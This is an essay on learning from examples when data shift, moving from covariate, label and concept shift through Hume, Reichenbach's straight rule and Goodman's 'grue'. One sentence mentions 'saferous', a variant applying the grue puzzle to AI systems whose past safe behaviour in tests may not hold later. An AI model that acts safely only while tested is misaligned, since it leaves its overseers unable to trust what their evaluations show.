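# Why learning from past examples relies on regularities when the data may shift

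## Learning from examples when the future may differ

Learning from examples means using cases with known answers to predict the answers in new cases. Children learn words this way, doctors learn to read symptoms, and spam filters learn to sort mail. Each case has an input, X, and an answer, Y, which technical papers usually call a "label". For a doctor, X might be a patient's symptoms and Y the illness causing them. These predictions succeed only to the extent that new cases resemble old ones in the ways that matter, which they don't always do.

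A distribution, written P(X,Y), gives the probability of each pairing of an input X with an answer Y. In a doctor's surgery in January, fever together with influenza is common and itchy eyes together with hay fever are rare; by June the reverse is true. A trainee who spends the winter in one surgery learns from cases that come from her training distribution. If she takes a post elsewhere in June, her new patients come from the deployment distribution. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, calls the two distributions "source" and "target", and notes that some authors use the term "dataset shift".

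The simplest assumption is that no shift occurs. Cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. Throws of a die are i.i.d. because no throw affects the next and the odds stay the same. Patients at a doctor's surgery meet neither condition, since three members of a household may arrive with the same infection and the odds of each illness change with the seasons. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the assumption of a shared distribution as a contract that deployment often breaks, as when a medical model moves to another hospital or a vision system is used with a new camera in a new climate.

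A surgery may not have a distribution in the sense that a die has one. In *Projection and Projectability*, the philosopher Corfield repeats a question he heard from Peter Grünwald, whether a probability distribution generated the writings of Tolstoy. A statistician can model *War and Peace* with probabilities, and improve the model, without it being clear what the true distribution would be. Some probability theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, hold that distributions only ever describe somebody's state of belief. Corfield still speaks as though distributions belonged to the world, because he thinks a follower of de Finetti can rephrase whatever he says.

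Differences between distributions have measurable effects. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied the requests that people type to language models, the programs behind chatbots. They grouped English prompts from a log of a million real queries by date, type of user and region, then tuned small open models on one group and tested them on another. They compared each model with one that had the same starting point and amount of tuning data, but whose examples came partly or entirely from the group being tested. Across 192 such settings, with another language model as judge, the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average. That figure measures lost comparisons, not lost accuracy, so a slightly worse answer counts as much as a useless one. Matching examples still made a difference even though both models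 had already learned from an enormous range of text before tuning. Broad training does make more situations familiar, as Zhao observes, but the mixture of sources is usually opaque, so it is hard to say which deployments it covers.

### Regularities and inductive bias

A learner gets from old cases to new ones by relying on a regularity, which is a pattern in observed cases that the learner can extend to unobserved ones. Philosophers call this extension projecting the regularity, and inference by projection is induction. The regularity "All leaves observed this year are green" has plenty of support from May to July, but, as Corfield remarks, nobody expects it to hold in November. Before his first visit to Canada, he expected the snow to be like Europe's, but he expected to hear the word "dude" a different number of times an hour. He used background knowledge to decide which parts of his European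 experience to project.

Examples alone never single out one pattern. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) imagine telling a learner that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asking what other strings might be. One learner guesses "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. Another guesses "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the original. Both guesses are consistent with the example, but the learners differ in inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one pattern over others that fit its data equally well.

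*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations besides their consistency with the examples. Used this way, the word is not a criticism. Such biases include a preference for simple patterns and knowledge of where the data came from. A learner without any bias could repeat its examples but could not predict anything beyond them.

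A young child who learns the word "ball" from a round blue ball extends it to other round things rather than other blue things. *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children and children with autism* describes this preference for shape as robust in typically developing children from about 18 months. The preference seems to come from experience. Most of the words children learn early name solid objects that are grouped by shape, such as spoons, and *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* cites training studies in which vocabulary plays a causal role in the bias. An inductive bias can therefore rest on a regularity in earlier examples, and it can mislead when that regularity doesn't hold, as when a child who has learned words like "cup" by shape has to learn "milk".

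### Kinds of shift

A distribution splits into parts in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y) is how often each answer occurs. P(Y|X) is the chance of each answer for a given input, and P(X|Y) is the chance of each input for a given answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses this notation to set out the common names for shifts, which depend on which of these probabilities changes.

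In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the distribution of labels given inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a learner trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the correct label for any given picture hasn't changed. The learner struggles because its training examples included no cartoons.

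In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, so some answers become more common and others less, but the inputs typical of each answer do not change. Illness is the standard example, because diseases cause symptoms. Suppose 90 of every 100 people with influenza have a fever, as do 10 of every 100 patients with something else. When one patient in ten has influenza, 100 patients include nine with influenza and a fever and nine with a fever from another cause, so a patient with a fever has influenza half the time. In an epidemic that affects half the patients, those counts become 45 and five, and a patient with a fever has influenza nine times in ten. A doctor who still treats a fever as an even chance of influenza will badly underestimate the risk, even though influenza causes fever as often as before.

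In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, and the same symptoms can call for a different diagnosis after psychiatrists revise the criteria. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates this as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what the learner is trying to estimate. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat, while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the switch from the pictures, so learning needs some assumption about how the training and deployment distributions are related.

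These categories can overlap. In the influenza example, P(Y|X) also changed, from one half to nine tenths for a patient with fever, so under a loose definition it is a concept shift as well. The stricter definition in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* also requires P(X) to stay fixed, which excludes the epidemic because fevers became more common. Real shifts may combine several changes, and Tasche analyses a class in which a label shift and a covariate shift follow one another. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(X) are prevalent in computer vision, where people label pictures consistently, whereas tables of data are prone to changes in P(Y|X) because they leave out variables that matter.

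Some shifts happen without anyone causing them. Demand for Santa hats falls after Christmas, for example, but a shop's recommendation system may keep offering them long afterward. Other shifts happen because people act on a model's predictions. Dive into Deep Learning gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender starts to decide by footwear, applicants catch on, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy.

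### The mushroom picker

Suppose someone is learning to pick mushrooms in a wood where an expert tells her whether each find is edible. She notices that a mushroom's colour correctly predicts whether it is edible in 90 of 100 cases, and its gills do so in 80. She then moves to a second wood, where colour is correct in only 10 of 100 cases and gills are still correct in 80. Her accuracy falls from 90% to 10% if she relies on colour, but stays at 80% if she relies on gills.

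Using both features would not have helped her. If half the mushrooms in each wood are edible and the two features mislead independently, colour is right nine times in 13 when the features disagree in the first wood. The best way to combine them is therefore to follow colour every time. As a result, the picker who makes the best possible use of the first wood's data does worst in the second.

Zhao writes the error in deployment as the error under the training distribution plus the error added by the change in distribution. For colour that is 10% plus 80 percentage points, and for gills 20% plus nothing. The picker can estimate the first term from her examples but not the second, because the data from the first wood don't show which pattern will last. She might just as well have moved to a wood where colour matches in 90 cases out of 100 and gills in 20. Gills seemed the cautious choice, but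 their error there would have risen by 60 points, from 20% to 80%.

She could only partly find out by looking around before she eats anything. Colour and gills give the same indication for 74 mushrooms in 100 in the first wood and for 26 in 100 in the second, so she would notice a change if she were attentive. But they would also agree for 26 in 100 in the wood where the gills fail, so she cannot tell that wood from the second without knowing which of the new mushrooms are edible.

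The kind of shift she faces depends on which features she records. If she records colour and gills, it is a concept shift, because the same combination now has a different chance of being edible. If she records only gills, there is no shift. Corfield argues more generally that a better choice of variables may make a shift disappear. He adds that, conversely, if the place and time of observation count as inputs, all learning faces covariate shift, because the learner always has to predict for a place or time that its examples did not include.

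Colour in this story is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails in other environments. An environment is one setting, such as a wood, a hospital or a year, with its own distribution. Zhao gives a model of the same form, with one feature whose relation to the answer is stable and another whose relation varies between environments. If the second feature is equally reliable in every training environment, a learner cannot tell from the data that it is unstable. If the picker had seen examples from two woods where colour was not equally reliable, he or she would at least have had reason to doubt it.

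Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that nearly built a medical test that relied on a shortcut. The company wanted to detect, from blood samples, a disease that mainly affects older men. Samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so it collected blood from university students. Some of the book's authors, who worked with the company, told it that a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but by using differences in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption that were unrelated to the disease. The book classifies the case as extreme covariate shift, which is correct if the blood itself determines the diagnosis. But for a classifier that had in effect learned to detect age, the relation between input and answer would have changed as soon as healthy older men were tested.

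Some real foragers have been poisoned by mushrooms that looked like edible ones they knew from another country. From November 2025 to March 2026, poison specialists in northern California handled 39 cases of suspected amatoxin poisoning from wild mushrooms, with three liver transplants and four deaths. Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues report in *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* that many of the patients had previously foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. A 49-year-old man ate mushrooms like those he had eaten in Mexico and died after seven days in hospital. It is unknown how reliably these people could identify edible mushrooms by appearance at home, so we can't give percentages like those in the example of the invented woods.

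The picker's trouble raises the question of why anyone should rely on regularities at all. She can answer that patterns have mostly held so far, but that argument is circular, as David Hume found in 1739, because it assumes that past patterns will continue. Even if she has no better option than to rely on some regularity, she still has to decide which, because her examples fit several patterns, including some that lead to different answers in the next wood. She gave 90 correct answers out of 100 in the first wood, but someone deciding whether to eat what she brings home from the second needs to know how well that record predicts her accuracy there.

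## 1739 to 1949: Hume's problem and Reichenbach's argument that nothing else can do better

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume wrote that if reason led people from observed cases to unobserved ones, it would rely on the principle that instances they have not experienced must resemble those they have. Philosophers call this principle the uniformity of nature. The mushroom picker depends on it even if she never leaves the first wood, because she has not seen the next mushroom there either. Hume concluded that no argument could support the principle.

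### Neither logic nor experience

Hume's best-known example, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), is bread. Nobody can tell from a loaf's colour and texture what makes it nourishing, but everyone expects it to nourish them because similar loaves have done so before. "Bread like this has nourished me" and "other bread like this will nourish me" are different statements, and Hume wanted to know what reasoning leads from the first to the second.

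Hume recognised two kinds of reasoning. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, establishes conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction. It cannot show that nature will stay uniform, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change. Hume could imagine something that fell from the clouds and looked like snow but tasted of salt, or trees that flourished in December and decayed in June. The other kind, which he called probable reasoning, starts from experience. Nature has been fairly uniform in our experience so far, but to conclude that it will remain so, we must assume that the future will resemble the past, which is what we were trying to prove.

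The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument as a list of premises. The last is that an inference is justified only if a chain of reasoning connects its premises to its conclusion. Some scholars doubt that Hume believed this. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological point, that people do not arrive at inductive beliefs by reasoning. Hume explained these beliefs by custom. Someone who has often felt heat near flames expects heat on seeing a flame. He did not advise anyone to give up this habit, and thought only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

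More elaborate reasoning does not escape the dilemma. Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction* (1966), extends it to every inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises, including the testing of scientific theories. Suppose that all the black balls drawn from an urn so far have tasted of liquorice. To deduce that the other black balls will too, we need a further premise, such as that balls of the same colour in this urn have the same flavour. But that premise also needs support, because it too covers balls that nobody has tasted. The i.i.d. assumption plays a similar role in statistics. Statisticians who grant it can use theorems to work out what to expect of new cases, but the assumption is itself partly about those cases.

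Salmon argues that we cannot avoid Hume's problem by claiming only that a pattern will *probably* continue. If "probably" means that such conclusions usually turn out true, nobody can show this without induction. If it means that the conclusions have the support our usual rules require, they are probable by definition, but that gives us no reason to expect most of them to come true.

### The chicken and the crystal gazer

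According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, philosophers only came to see justifying induction as a distinct problem in the twentieth century. Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) contains its most famous illustration, in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. On the last morning, the chicken had more evidence than ever that the man's arrival meant food. Russell remarked that a more refined view of the uniformity of nature would have been useful to the chicken.

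A more refined view might be that people feed chickens in order to eat them, but this is another regularity that has to continue. In *On Induction*, the chapter that contains the chicken, Russell considers someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow because of the laws of motion. There is far more evidence for those laws than for the sunrise alone, but the only reason to think they will operate tomorrow is that they have operated so far.

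Russell argues that we can't establish that the future will resemble the past by pointing out that it always has. Every past day was once in the future, but those days give us experience only of "past futures", not of "future futures". He adds that the same difficulty applies to any step from examined to unexamined cases, including cases in the past. A geologist takes that step when using present-day laws to explain how a rock formed long before anyone was there to watch.

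Russell also thought that experience could not refute induction. A European who had seen only white swans might reasonably have judged that all swans were probably white, and the discovery of black ones doesn't show that he reasoned badly from what he knew. Russell concluded that we must either accept the principle of induction as self-evident or give up justifying our expectations about the future.

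The most natural defence of induction is still that it works. Science has produced predictions and technologies that no other method can match, so we should expect it to continue to do so. Hume had already objected that this is circular. The philosopher Max Black replied that it isn't circular in the usual sense, because the conclusion is not among the premises and the argument only uses the rule it is meant to show is reliable.

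Salmon showed that a user of the opposite rule, counter-induction, can argue in the same way. Counter-induction is the rule that if most observed cases have had a feature, the next one will lack it. A counter-inductivist who has met mostly dark-eyed Italians expects the next Italian to have light eyes. This rule has usually failed, but by counter-induction a history of failure is a reason to expect success next time, so a counter-inductivist can cite every past mistake in the rule's favour. Salmon also imagined a crystal gazer who looks into his ball to check his method and sees that crystal gazing works and that science is about to have a run of bad luck.

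The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses one reply, that we should trust our basic rules until we have a specific reason to doubt them. We have a reason to doubt counter-induction, since it has mostly led to false conclusions. This is a fair answer for someone who already trusts induction, but it can't persuade anyone else, because past failures count against a rule only if past performance is a guide to future performance. David Papineau, who defends the inductive argument for induction, concedes that it won't convince a sceptic. At most, the argument is a check that people who rely on induction have consistent beliefs.

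### Reichenbach's argument

Hans Reichenbach accepted both halves of Hume's dilemma but argued, first in 1938 and more fully in a 1949 book on probability, that Hume had asked for too much. Hume assumed that justifying induction requires showing that its conclusions are true. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach compares our position to that of a patient with a grave disease. The doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save the patient but does know that nothing else could, and that is a good enough reason to operate.

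The doctor knows this from experience, and so by induction. Reichenbach acknowledged the difference and said that he needed a proof that made no use of induction. Herbert Feigl later called this kind of defence "vindication". It shows that a method is the best available for a goal without showing that it will succeed.

Reichenbach therefore had to say exactly what the goal was. Suppose that *m* of the first *n* cases in a series have some feature. The observed frequency is

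fₙ = m/n

This frequency has a limit *p* if, for every margin ε greater than zero, however small, there is some number of cases *N* such that

|fₙ − p| < ε for all n ≥ N

In other words, the frequency may vary at first, but for any margin, it eventually stays within that margin of *p* for good. Reichenbach held that the aim of induction is to find series of events whose frequencies have limits. A law without exceptions, such as "bread always nourishes", is the special case in which the frequency is 1.

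The existence of a limit is a much weaker assumption than i.i.d. data. A series that alternates between 1 and 0 has a limiting frequency of one half, although each symbol is determined by the one before. But assuming that a limit exists is still a substantial assumption about the world, and Reichenbach did not claim to know that it was true.

His method, now known as the straight rule, is to take the frequency observed so far as the limiting frequency. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science* (2026), imagines that 800 of 1,000 people who ate death caps died. Someone who follows the rule estimates that the limiting frequency of death is about 0.8, and revises that estimate if later cases change the observed frequency.

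The straight rule must eventually succeed if the observed frequency has a limit, because the rule's estimate is the observed frequency, which by definition comes within any chosen margin of the limit and stays there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin whose first four tosses are heads, heads, tails, tails. After three tosses the frequency of heads is two thirds, so someone using a margin of 0.05 supposes that it will stay between about 0.62 and 0.72. The fourth toss lowers the frequency to one half, which is outside that range, so she makes a new estimate. If the series has a limit, she will need only a finite number of such corrections before she makes an estimate that lasts.

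The whole argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Either the frequency has a limit or it does not.
2. If it has one, the straight rule will find it in the long run.
3. If it has none, no method will find it.
4. Therefore, if any method can find a limit, the straight rule can.

Unlike the appeal to science's record, this argument doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. The second premise follows from the definition of a limit, and the third is trivially true, since nobody can find what does not exist. Reichenbach showed that using the straight rule can't leave someone who wants to find limiting frequencies worse off in the long run. A crystal gazer has no such guarantee, because his method might fail even in a uniform world.

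Reichenbach did not show that any limit exists, or that any particular estimate is close to it. He called such estimates "posits" and compared them to bets on a horse. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, notes that a gambler usually knows the odds, whereas someone who bets that a series has a limit does not. Reichenbach said that taking one's chance in this situation meant only that nobody had proved success impossible.

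Laurence BonJour, quoted in Shaffer's *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction* (2019), holds that this argument does not solve Hume's problem, because it gives no reason to think that inductive conclusions are even likely to be true and is compatible with the deepest scepticism. Reichenbach would have agreed that it gives no such reason. In a 1949 letter he told Russell that his defence of induction required no belief that its posits were true, and he thought this a merit. According to Shaffer, Russell was willing to accept principles about the world that we know independently of experience, and to base induction on them. Reichenbach refused to assume any such knowledge, so he could offer only practical reasons for induction.

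I think BonJour is right that the vindication doesn't show how likely the next prediction is to be correct. It is an argument about which method to use when nobody knows that likelihood, and whether it succeeds even at that depends on the objections that follow.

### The long run and the rival rules

The guarantee concerns only the long run, which nobody ever reaches, and Reichenbach's critics like to quote John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead." However many cases we have seen, the observed frequency may still be as far from the limit as possible.

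The mushroom picker's case shows how slowly the straight rule can approach a limit. Colour was right for 90 of her 100 mushrooms in the first wood, but is right for only one in ten in the second. Suppose she stays in the second wood for good, and the expert comes with her and keeps telling her the answers. The limiting frequency with which colour is correct is now 10%, and the straight rule's estimate will converge on that figure. But after 100 mushrooms in the second wood her overall figure is still about 50%, and it takes about 1,500 to bring it down to 15%. A limit can exist even though the distribution has shifted, and the rule then still succeeds, but the old data delay it. She would learn faster if she threw away her records from the first wood, but only because the change is permanent.

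Briesen replies that the guarantee still holds, and that we never know whether we have reached the limit simply because science is open-ended. Another reply is that a method with no guarantee in the long run can have none in the short run either, so the long-run guarantee is at least a minimum requirement. Both points are correct, but meeting a minimum requirement does little to recommend a method if many others meet it too. Reichenbach also introduced a "practical limit", for a series that settles down within the number of cases people can observe. This makes the guarantee more useful, but it applies only if the world is orderly enough for the series to settle that soon.

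Many methods meet the requirement, because adding any correction that shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows gives a new rule with the same limit as the straight rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correction works out as (1 − 2fₙ)/n. If the first toss of a coin is heads, the straight rule estimates the frequency of heads as 1, and the new rule estimates it as 0. After eight tosses with three heads, the estimates are 0.375 and about 0.406. After 1,000 tosses, they differ by at most 0.001.

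That rival is harmless, but others cause trouble for Reichenbach's argument. One rule estimates zero for the first million cases, whatever happens, and follows the straight rule from then on. Its estimates also converge to the limit whenever one exists. For any finite set of data and any estimate, some rule gives that estimate now and still converges to the limit if there is one. Salmon thought Reichenbach's approach was the most promising one available, but he concluded for this reason that it justified far too many rules.

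Reichenbach gave two reasons to prefer the straight rule, that it is simpler to use and that it carries the smallest risk. He meant simplicity as convenience, which he said had no bearing on truth, so it can't show that the straight rule gets close to the limit sooner. Franz Huber has argued that we needn't choose between the rules on principle, just as we needn't justify using one of several equivalent systems of deductive logic. But equivalent systems of logic allow the same inferences, whereas these rules can disagree about every prediction anyone will ever make. Preferring the straight rule is therefore an inductive bias, which may be sensible but doesn't follow from the guarantee.

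### Declining to predict

Someone who expects every method to fail in a disorderly world might prefer to make no predictions. Suspending judgement gains us nothing if we want only to hold as many true beliefs as possible. But we also want to avoid false beliefs, and in a world where relative frequencies do not converge to limits, the person who suspends judgement avoids them while the inductivist does not. Briesen accepts that, given both aims, Reichenbach's argument no longer shows that induction is the best option.

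Reichenbach compared the inductivist to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. He doesn't know whether there are any fish, but he should cast his net, because otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. As Marc Lange points out, this assumes that the man loses nothing by casting the net. A hungry walker who eats an unfamiliar mushroom may lose far more than the meal he would miss by leaving it alone.

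The usual reply is that we have to act, and so have to predict. In Reichenbach's example, a driver who wants to go right but has no expectations about what the steering wheel does might as well turn it left. Briesen thinks this practical necessity is probably the only answer to the objection, and that it makes the vindication depend on more than our interest in the truth.

The reply works better against suspending all judgement than against suspending it in a particular case. The walker who leaves the mushroom expects the bread at home to nourish her and the uneaten mushroom not to harm her, so her caution relies on induction. Someone who gave up induction entirely would have no reason to think that leaving the mushroom was safer than eating it. The objection therefore shows that "use the straight rule" is no reason to act on every estimate the rule produces, but it doesn't provide a general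 alternative to induction.

### Soothsayers and irregular worlds

Briesen considers a fifth objection the most damaging, and critics were making it by 1936. If the frequency of death among people who eat death caps never settled down, it would have no limit for anyone to find. But a soothsayer with perfect foresight could still predict correctly whether each person would die. So Reichenbach's third premise is true if success means finding a limit, but false if it means predicting what happens, which is what most of us want from induction.

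No supernatural powers are necessary. Consider a series made of blocks of 1s and 0s, in which each block is twice as long as the one before:

1 00 1111 00000000 …

At the end of every block of 0s, exactly one third of the symbols so far are 1s. At the end of every block of 1s after the first, the share is slightly more than two thirds. The frequency swings between these values forever, so there is no limit for the straight rule to estimate. Yet the series is easy to predict by guessing that each symbol will be the same as the last. That guess is wrong only when a new block begins, which happens less and less often. The table compares this method with one more like the straight rule, guessing whichever symbol has been more common so far. The table leaves out the first symbol and doesn't count ties as errors.

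| Blocks completed | Symbols so far | Share of 1s | Errors when guessing the last symbol | Errors when guessing the commoner symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 33% | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 68% | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 63 | 33% | 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 33% | 9 | 341 |

Reichenbach replied that if the soothsayer is reliable, the frequency of her correct predictions has a high limit, which the straight rule will find. Her reliability is itself a regularity. We also could not distinguish her from a fraud without checking her record, and relying on that record is induction. The same answer applies to the blocks. The symbols have no limiting frequency, but the frequency with which a symbol matches the one before it has a limit of 1.

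This shows that a world in which some method succeeds consistently must have some regularity, but not that induction about *events* does as well as the soothsayer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Brian Skyrms, distinguishes two levels. At the first, people apply methods to events, such as deaths or symbols. At the second, they apply methods to other methods, by asking how often each has been right. Reichenbach's answer supports the straight rule at the second level. At the first, someone who counts deaths still has no limit to find, while the soothsayer keeps predicting correctly. An inductivist who notices this and follows her will do well, but only by replacing his own predictions with hers.

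Reichenbach called a world "predictable" if it is orderly enough for us to construct *some* series with a limit. The world of the blocks qualifies, since we can construct the series of matches and mismatches. But the straight rule applies to a series that somebody has already chosen. A person who counts 1s and a person who counts matches both follow the rule, and only the second finds a limit. A world can therefore lack the regularity that one person is looking for and contain another, although Reichenbach's first premise can make uniformity seem like something a world simply has or lacks. Nelson Goodman later argued that even a perfect record leaves open which regularity to project.

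### Applying the rule to methods

Reichenbach never explained how induction about methods was supposed to justify induction about events. Briesen describes two ways to complete the argument. One is Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction, which combines the predictions of rival methods according to their past success. The other, Briesen's own, keeps the straight rule and applies it in two steps.

Briesen calls a method reliable if the limiting frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, say 0.8. If there are reliable methods, the straight rule will identify them in the long run, because it will find the limits of their success rates. If there are none, no procedure can identify one. So the straight rule is at least as good as any other way of looking for reliable methods. The soothsayer does not undermine this version of the argument, because the rule can find her method, just as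 it can find the method of guessing the last symbol in the series of blocks.

The second step is to compare the methods people actually use. Briesen thinks it reasonable to suppose that induction about events, and scientific methods generally, have a better record than clairvoyants and miracle healers. If so, the straight rule favours science. Briesen denies that this argument from experience is circular, because it uses induction about methods to support induction about events, and the first step has already defended induction about methods without appealing to experience. If some other method built up a better record, the same reasoning would favour that method.

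A success rate may not have a limit either. In the series of blocks, the success rate of guessing the more common symbol moves forever between about a half and two thirds. Briesen considers a better method whose success rate keeps moving between 0.81 and 0.99. By his definition this method isn't reliable, which seems wrong. He suggests either accepting this result or relaxing the definition so that a rate that stays within a narrow band counts as having a limit. The second option seems preferable, because anyone who kept score would eventually see the rate stay above 0.8.

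Briesen acknowledges that the other old objections are harder to remove. The guarantee still concerns the long run, whereas the record of science is finite. The straight rule also still has rivals that lead to the same limits. One of them might give results that favour clairvoyants for the next thousand years before it agreed with the straight rule about science. Briesen again appeals to the simplicity of the straight rule, so his second step is only as strong as that appeal. He has repaired the false premise, but he gives no new reason to accept Reichenbach's replies to these two objections.

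His proposal does make a practical difference to the mushroom picker. She would need about 1,500 mushrooms from the second wood to estimate colour's reliability there to within five percentage points, but to choose between colour and gills she only has to compare their records. Gills are correct 80% of the time in both woods, and colour's overall record falls below that after about 15 mushrooms in the second wood. If she had first examined 1,000 mushrooms in the first wood instead of 100, with colour correct for 900, she would switch to gills only after about 143, because a longer record of success takes more failures to outweigh.

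## 1955 to 1996: why the data do not say which regularity will last

The mushroom picker compares colour with gills because those are the two patterns she noticed, but other rules fit her records from the first wood equally well. One is to go by colour in the first wood and by the opposite of colour everywhere else. In the first wood, this rule gives the same answers as colour, so it is also right for 90 of her 100 mushrooms. In the second wood, colour is right one time in ten, so this rule is right nine times in ten. In advance, the rule would have seemed unlikely to work, but her records gave her no evidence for preferring colour to it.

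### Emeralds that are grue

Nelson Goodman posed this puzzle in 1955 with emeralds. A thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. All emeralds examined so far are green, and since t is still in the future, they are all grue too. The straight rule gives both green and grue a frequency of 1. But someone who projects "green" expects emeralds first observed after t to be green, while someone who projects "grue" expects them to be blue.

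No emerald changes colour in this example, as Corfield points out, though readers sometimes think the stones do. The word "grue" only connects a stone's colour with the date when someone first sees it. The construction works for any property, and a recent variant, "saferous", applies it to AI systems that have behaved safely in tests so far.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we have to mention a time to define "grue". But suppose people grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to things observed before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. They would have to define green things as those that are grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time. When Goodman was writing, many philosophers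 hoped to work out which evidence supports which conclusion from the logical form of sentences alone. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" have the same form, so form alone can't determine which one the evidence supports.

Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past doesn't separate them either. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, imagines that tomorrow the sky is still blue but apples no longer have seeds. Tomorrow would then resemble today in one respect but not the other, and someone who knew only that nature was uniform would not know which resemblance to expect. If the emeralds that people first see after t turned out to be blue, nature would have been uniform with respect to grue.

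Goodman's own solution was that "green" is "entrenched". People have projected it successfully many times, and it has become established in the language, whereas "grue" has no such history. Corfield tests the idea with a remote island where people have observed thousands of "denkos", all of them "hesty" and "heslin". We might expect the next denko to be hesty, but doubt that it will be heslin on learning that the islanders use the word "hesty" and that "heslin" is an invention like "grue". But an invented word doesn't always spoil a prediction. If an "emeraphire" is either an emerald observed before t or a sapphire not observed before t, then "All emeraphires are grue" is, as far as anyone knows, true.

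Entrenchment describes well which words people are willing to project, and a vocabulary that has survived for centuries may well hold much knowledge about which properties occur together. But entrenchment is a record of past success, and Hume had already explained why past success can't justify expecting "green" to keep working. A speaker of the grue language could cite the same successes, because whenever it was correct to predict that an emerald would be green, it was also correct to predict that it would be grue.

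### Kinds, causes and local facts

Corfield thinks the problem with "grue" involves more than vocabulary. We expect "grue" to fail because, from what we know of mineralogy and optics, we can't conceive of any connection between a stone's colour and the date of its discovery. Philosophers have tried to describe this sort of knowledge in terms of natural kinds, which are categories whose members share certain features necessarily. On this view, an emerald has to be green, though it may happen to weigh 50 grams. By contrast, "All the coins in my pocket are silver" may be just as true of the cases observed so far, but anyone can falsify it by putting a copper coin in the pocket.

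If you see an unfamiliar animal suckling its young in an African rainforest, you will immediately believe a great deal about its anatomy, physiology and genetics, although you have seen only one. If the first 20 animals of that species all have a bald patch, you will probably suspect a local skin disease and not expect the patch in the rest. We draw these different conclusions because we know from evolution and zoology which features members of a species share. The number of cases can't explain the difference, since one case supports a confident conclusion here and 20 do not.

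Knowing the causes can play a similar role. Corfield says that if we know which inputs bring about the answer, we are more willing to trust a prediction when the distribution of the *other* inputs changes. A picker who knew that a mushroom's species determines both its gills and its poison, and that its colour varies with the soil, would have a reason to rely on gills rather than colour in a new wood. She would have this reason before seeing any mushrooms there, and she could not have got it by counting how often each feature predicted poison correctly in the first wood.

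The philosopher John Norton takes this line of thought further in his "material theory of induction", arguing that there is no universal rule of induction and that every good induction depends on facts about its own subject matter. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) sets out his view alongside a related criticism of Hume that Elliott Sober had made earlier. Every induction requires some assumption about the world, but it doesn't follow that all inductions require the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother. If there is no general principle of uniformity, Hume cannot ask us to prove one.

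People learned the local facts by induction too. The zoologist's confidence about mammals depends on earlier observations and on further facts that connected those observations with unobserved animals. Those facts were learned the same way, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Samir Okasha, who also defends the local view, finds a regress less worrying than an enormous untestable assumption underlying everything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter, and they doubt that Norton escapes the sceptic. I agree with them that the local view is still an improvement, because it matches how people argue about actual predictions. For example, someone who doubts that the next animal will have a bald patch asks about skin disease, not whether nature is uniform.

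Corfield's remark that all learning faces covariate shift, once place and time count as inputs, applies to the emeralds. "Green" and "grue" agree throughout the region where there are data and differ outside it. A learner can generalize from one region to the other only by ignoring the date, which we usually do without noticing. Corfield gives an example from handwritten digit recognition. The top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training examples but in only 20% of the test examples, and it has made no difference to which digit the image shows. Most people would ignore the change, but they would be much less confident in doing so if the same numbers came with meaningless labels instead of the words "top left pixel".

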